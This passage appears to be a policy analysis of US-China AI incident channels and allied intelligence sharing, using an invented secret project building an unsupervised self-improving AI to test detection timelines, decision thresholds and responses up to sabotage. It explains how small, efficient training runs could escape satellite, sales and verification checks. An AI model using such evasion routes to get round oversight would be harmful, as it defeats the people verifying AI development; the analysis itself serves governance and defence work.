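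In September, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reported that China has also insisted that the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI.

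In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China were still setting up the channel, a direct line for either to warn the other promptly of a serious incident, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected them to exchange advice on testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month and, Bessent said, agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting included this agreement. The Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had led the first round of the dialogue in September, and that the next would take place on 27 November.

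The September announcements didn't define an incident or name the officials who would answer a call. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether "incident" would cover a stolen model, an AI-assisted break-in or a market crash. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that one likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Each government would have to make its own companies report such events, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an event must be before one told the other. Triolo also thought the channel would need technical staff.

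A warning of this kind could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally entered a Chinese power grid, Washington could tell Beijing that it wasn't an attack and supply the times and accounts involved. Beijing might still suspect a lie, but it would have more reason to believe the warning if it came before the Chinese noticed the intrusion and if the details matched what Chinese engineers then found in their records.

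Neither government has said that the channel would carry intelligence about hidden projects, but it could do so in a limited way if the project belonged to neither of them. Suppose the United States learned that a criminal group was training a hacking model in a third country, on chips rented from a Chinese cloud company. Washington could give Beijing the name of the account without revealing how it found the account. China could then check the tip against the company's records and close the account within hours.

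## The arrangements compared on one hidden AI project

None of the existing arrangements was designed to find hidden AI projects. They differ most in whether members have to share intelligence and who can act on a warning. The last row of the table describes a proposal that no government has adopted.

| Arrangement | Members | Duty to share | What they exchange | What they usually withhold | Who decides to act | Fit to a hidden AI project |
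|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-country sharing | Any two governments | None, unless they agree one | Reports, tips, some raw material | The source's name and access to the source | The recipient | Best route for an informant's story, but slow to reach anyone else |
| Five Eyes signals exchange | 5 countries | Yes, for foreign communications | Intercepts and translations | Some methods; exceptions both sides accept | Each government | Good for messages; leaves out sales records and informants |
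| Proliferation Security Initiative | 116 countries | None; a promise of quick procedures | Tips about cargo | The source, often the reason | The flag state or port state | Useful only while chips travel; its text covers weapons |
| Australia Group | 42 countries and the EU | A political promise to report refusals | Denial notices, past cases | The intelligence behind a refusal | The exporting government | A model for chip notices; covers chemical and biological goods |
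| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 48 countries | The same promise, for dual-use goods | Denial notices, trends | As above, and probably more because Russia and China attend | The exporting government | The same model, with less candour |
| Intelligence for the IAEA | Governments that choose to help | None | Photographs, documents | Sources, copies of papers | The agency's board, then the host | Suits fixed sites; no powers over AI |
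| AI testing institutes | Mainly Britain and the United States | None made public | Test methods and results | Companies' secrets | Each government | Can judge a model, but not find a hidden one |
| US–China channel | 2 countries | A promise to warn of serious incidents | Incident warnings | Not yet clear | Each government | Suits accidents |
| Draft AI agreement | Open to all, led by the United States and China | Only for forbidden training runs, probably at home | Declarations, volunteered intelligence | Whatever the supplier keeps back | The United States and China jointly, for inspections | Written for the purpose |

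Few of these arrangements give anyone new powers. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026), for example, leaves every licence decision to the country concerned. The government that has to act may therefore have seen very little of the evidence.

### An invented project

The project and dates in this example are invented. Thirty researchers have moved into a disused cold store in a country outside the Five Eyes but friendly with Britain and Australia. They have 32 servers containing 256 H100-equivalents, which would have cost about $8 million in 2025. A private foundation pays for everything, and the host government doesn't know the project exists. The researchers believe they have found a much more efficient way to train AI and want to build a system that improves itself without human supervision.

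Satellites would probably miss the project. At the ratio used earlier, the chips would draw about a third of a megawatt. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, 100 such chips fit in a 12-metre container, and the outdoor cooling units look like those on many commercial buildings. The paper describes software that searched satellite pictures for data centres and recognised every one above 10 megawatts, but missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records wouldn't help much either, because a cold store draws steady power day and night, like a data centre.

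The project's size wouldn't alarm anyone. The researchers plan a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Scher and colleagues set their limit there because they didn't expect models below it to be dangerous with current methods. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about three times as much compute to train. The project is dangerous only if the new method works, which is very hard to judge from outside.

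### What each ally would pass on

Canada has intercepted a message in which the foundation's manager asks a builder to prepare the cold store for 32 units and not to tell the ministry. Under the published Five Eyes terms, Canada would send the full message to the other four members without being asked. But the message doesn't mention AI, and American analysts looking for sites with 10,000 chips might never read it. Canada would need its partners' agreement to show the message to anyone else. It would be especially reluctant to tell the host, because the host would then learn that Canada was intercepting messages there.

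Japan has a reseller's record of the sale, which gives the serial numbers, the cold store's address and the name of the buyer, supposedly a dairy company. Sharing the record would not endanger anyone's life, so Japan could hand over a complete copy. But Japan has no reason to look for it. Nobody refused the sale, so there is no denial notice to send. Japan would probably share the record only after another government asked about the address and, as with Megaspeed, that could take months.

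The Netherlands has an informant among the thirty researchers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including spies and whistleblowers, as a highly feasible way to detect secret projects. But informants are easy to expose in a team this small. If the Dutch repeated something the chief scientist had said at lunch, they might narrow the suspects to the four people who heard it. They would therefore send a sanitised report, perhaps saying only that a source with direct access had described a new training method and an attempt to build a self-improving system.

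The Dutch have recently been cautious with the United States, so they would probably send the report to Britain alone. They would forbid Britain to pass it on or alert the host, and they might refuse to let British officers question the informant, as Germany did with Curveball.

Britain would then be the only country with both the Canadian message and the Dutch report. If it also got the Japanese record, it could be fairly sure the servers were in the cold store. But a secretive start-up training a harmless model would leave the same message and sales record. Only the informant says what the chips are for, so the other two clues do little to confirm the most important part of his story.

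### The time available

Scher and colleagues expect such a run to take two years on 16 H100s. The invented project has 16 times as many chips, so it would need about 46 days (730 ÷ 16). This assumes that the chips achieve half their theoretical speed, which the paper calls realistic but optimistic. At a quarter of their theoretical speed, the run would take 91 days, and most teams also lose time to failed attempts.

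A team that modified an existing model could be much quicker. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. The draft agreement therefore sets a lower limit, 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, on further training of older models. The 256 chips would reach that limit in less than five days.

Suppose the researchers train their model from scratch, and the allies work fairly quickly:

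1. **Day 8.** The informant, who became worried once training started, talks to the Dutch.
2. **Day 17.** Britain receives the sanitised report. The Dutch have taken seven working days, as the American guidance would allow.
3. **Day 20.** A British analyst connects it with the Canadian message.
4. **Day 29.** After another seven working days, Canada and the Netherlands let Britain ask Japan about the address.
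5. **Day 33.** Japan finds the sale and sends Britain a copy.
6. **Day 46.** The training run ends.

The allies have 13 days left to act. But if the approval Britain requested on day 20 took a month, as such approvals sometimes do, it would arrive on day 50, after the run had ended.

The real cases took anything from a day to a decade.

| Case | What took the time | Time taken | Compared with a 46-day run |
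|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's warning about Fable 5 | From the warning to the American order | About a day | 2% of a run |
| The *BBC China* | From identifying the cargo to reaching Italy | Under two weeks | Less than a third of a run |
| Megaspeed | From the start of Singapore's investigation until it learned of American interest | More than four months | Nearly 3 runs |
| The Aperia case | From the first alleged false statement to the arrests | 15 months | 10 runs |
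| Nuclear Suppliers Group control lists | From starting a full review to agreeing 54 changes | Three years | 24 runs |
| Curveball | From his first reports until the CIA questioned him | About four years | More than 30 runs |
| Iran's weapons work | From the first documents to the IAEA's conclusion | Ten years | 80 runs |

In the two quickest cases, officials already knew which model or ship was involved and could get help from whoever controlled it. The Curveball and Iran cases took years partly because the governments with the evidence restricted access to it. The invented project has the same problem because the Dutch are protecting the only person who knows its purpose.

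The draft agreement's timetable would be just about fast enough if the host had joined. A government accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, and inspectors can enter a day after the United States and China approve a visit. The whole process could take about a week if both countries approved immediately.

More efficient algorithms would leave much less time. After another year of the threefold yearly savings described earlier, the researchers could get the same result in about 15 days and finish before Britain received the Dutch report. Another advance as large as the transformer would cut the run to about six days, so it would end before the informant spoke.

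The researchers could instead use the savings to buy fewer chips. After three years of the same trend, they could do the work in 46 days with about ten chips, below the draft agreement's limit of 16. If anyone found a brain-like method a hundred times as efficient, they would need only three chips. That would leave no cold store to visit and no unusual sale for Japan to find.

Police could stop the project after training ends by seizing the servers before anyone copies the weights, since the researchers still have to test the system and put it to use. Relying on this would be a large risk for the allies, because copying the weights might take only hours.

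### Why one warning leads to different decisions

Suppose Britain gets permission to share everything with Canada and Australia, and all three put the probability of a dangerous project at 36%, the figure that one informant's report produced in the Iraq example. Canada might still want to act while Australia prefers to wait.

Let *B* be what a country saves by acting against a real project, and *C* what it loses by acting on a false alarm. (*B* and *C* are amounts here, not the states in the smelter example.) If the project is real with probability *p*, the expected saving is *p* × *B* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*. The expected saving is larger than the expected loss when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*).

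Canada has little trade with the host. It expects to save $900 million by stopping a real project and to lose $100 million by acting on a false suspicion. Its threshold for acting is therefore a 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%, probability that the project is real. At 36%, the expected saving is $324 million and the expected loss is $64 million, so Canada should act.

Australia would also save $900 million, but it thinks a false accusation would cost it just as much, because it buys fuel from the host and uses one of the host's naval bases. Its threshold is therefore 50%. At 36%, its expected loss of $576 million exceeds the same expected saving of $324 million, so it should wait.

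Neither country has misread the evidence, and sending Australia the Dutch report again wouldn't change its mind. New independent evidence might, and so might a way of acting that would harm Australia less. Canada could also offer to make the accusation itself, so that Australia would keep its base whatever the police found.

The calculation leaves out several things, including the chance that an action fails and the possible benefit of waiting. If Canada's plan had only an even chance of stopping the project, its expected benefit would halve and its threshold would rise to about 18%. A country that expects useful evidence tomorrow may do better to wait if it still has 13 days, but not if the run ends tonight.

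At 36%, about two in three such suspicions would be wrong. Thirty innocent researchers might lose their work and their reputations because of a mistake, and Canada would set *C* too low if it counted only its own losses and left out theirs.

The formula also gives disturbing answers when *B* is enormous. A government that thought superintelligence could kill everyone might judge that stopping it would do 10,000 times as much good as a false alarm would do harm, and would then act at a probability of 0.01%. Almost any rumour would meet that standard, including a forged one. The formula's supporters could reply that people accept large sacrifices to prevent much less serious disasters. But a government that raided 10,000 buildings to find one real project would soon lose the help of allies and informants, and that loss belongs in *C* as well. A very low threshold is easier to defend for a step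 that does little harm and can be reversed, such as asking a question.

### Possible actions, from mild to severe

*How to Catch a GPU* doesn't cover what should happen after someone finds a violation. The evidence a government needs before it acts depends on how much harm its action would do if the government were wrong.

| Action | Evidence it needs | Consent it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet inquiry | One report worth checking | The supplier's, if the question would reveal the report |
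| Diplomatic approach | Enough to identify the building and explain the concern | Every supplier whose information the host would see |
| Cutting supply | The buyer, the goods and a legal ground | The seller's government, or the host for electricity |
| Sanctions | A case that can survive public and legal challenge | The sanctioning government, and its partners if they act jointly |
| Sabotage | Near certainty about the place, the purpose and the danger | The host's, or a strong claim of self-defence; also that of suppliers who restricted the use of their intelligence |

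Britain's question to Japan is a quiet inquiry. Britain could also send someone from its embassy to look at the cold store. Either step would do little harm if the informant were wrong, though a clumsy visit could alert the researchers.

A diplomatic approach is probably best here, because the host is friendly and didn't know about the project. Britain could show a trusted minister the Japanese sales record and ask why a dairy company needed $8 million of AI servers. Britain would need Japan's permission to share the record, but it wouldn't have to mention the Canadian message or the Dutch informant. Local police or fire inspectors could then visit within days. They would need a lawful reason to stop the work, such as a false customs declaration, and the minister's office would have to keep the visit secret. If someone there warned the foundation, the researchers could move the weights before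 the police arrived.

Cutting off the supply of chips would come too late, since the researchers already have all 32 servers. The local electricity company could stop the run in minutes, but only the host could order it to do so.

Sanctions could freeze the foundation's money, but the foundation has already paid for the servers. Governments would also have to defend the sanctions publicly, which might expose the informant. Under the draft agreement, members should try sanctions before force, except in emergencies and "time-sensitive situations". A government could easily say that a 46-day run qualifies and go straight to sabotage without breaking the agreement.

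Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet as a precedent for sabotage. This cyberweapon, reportedly built jointly by the United States and Israel, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Centrifuges are hard to replace, but a research team with a backup might recover from erased files in a few days. Allies worried about legal complicity might also refuse to supply the network details. If the host country consented, its police could unplug the servers, and sabotage would be unnecessary. Without that consent, attacking an innocent company in a friendly country might do three times as much harm as stopping a real project would prevent, which would put the threshold at 75%, far above 36%.

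### If the project were in an allied country

Suppose the cold store were in Australia and the Australian government didn't know about it. Canada might not have the message, because the published Five Eyes terms exclude communications inside member countries. But the Dutch could warn Australia directly, and Australian police could search the building if they had legal grounds. This might take only two or three days once the Dutch agreed.

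Stopping the project would be much harder if Australia were paying for it. The Dutch might not tell Britain at all, for fear that a British officer would tell an Australian colleague. Any British action would also put all of Britain's cooperation with Australia at risk. If Britain thought a false accusation would do it nine times as much harm as stopping a real project would prevent, it would need to be 90% sure the project was real before acting. It would probably raise the matter privately with a few Australian officials and accept whatever assurance they gave, and sanctions would be very unlikely.

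### If the project belonged to a known company

Now suppose the thirty researchers work for a registered AI company that rents the cold store under its own name. *How to Catch a GPU* cites an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts. A site with 256 chips is therefore not unusual, and the allies would learn almost nothing from the sale and the message.

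Analysts should then start from a lower probability, such as the one in 100 considered earlier. A single report would raise it to only about 5%, which is below Canada's threshold of 10%, so even Canada should wait. A second, independent report would raise it to about 20%, and Canada should then act while Australia continues to wait.

The allies could check more easily by asking the company to let government testers examine its model. If its method worked, the company would fear losing the secret to foreign competitors, especially if the request came from a country with large AI companies. The host could use its own testers, or choose some from a country without a competing company, and promise not to pass on details of the method. A company that still refused might be hiding something dangerous, or it might be protecting its only valuable invention.
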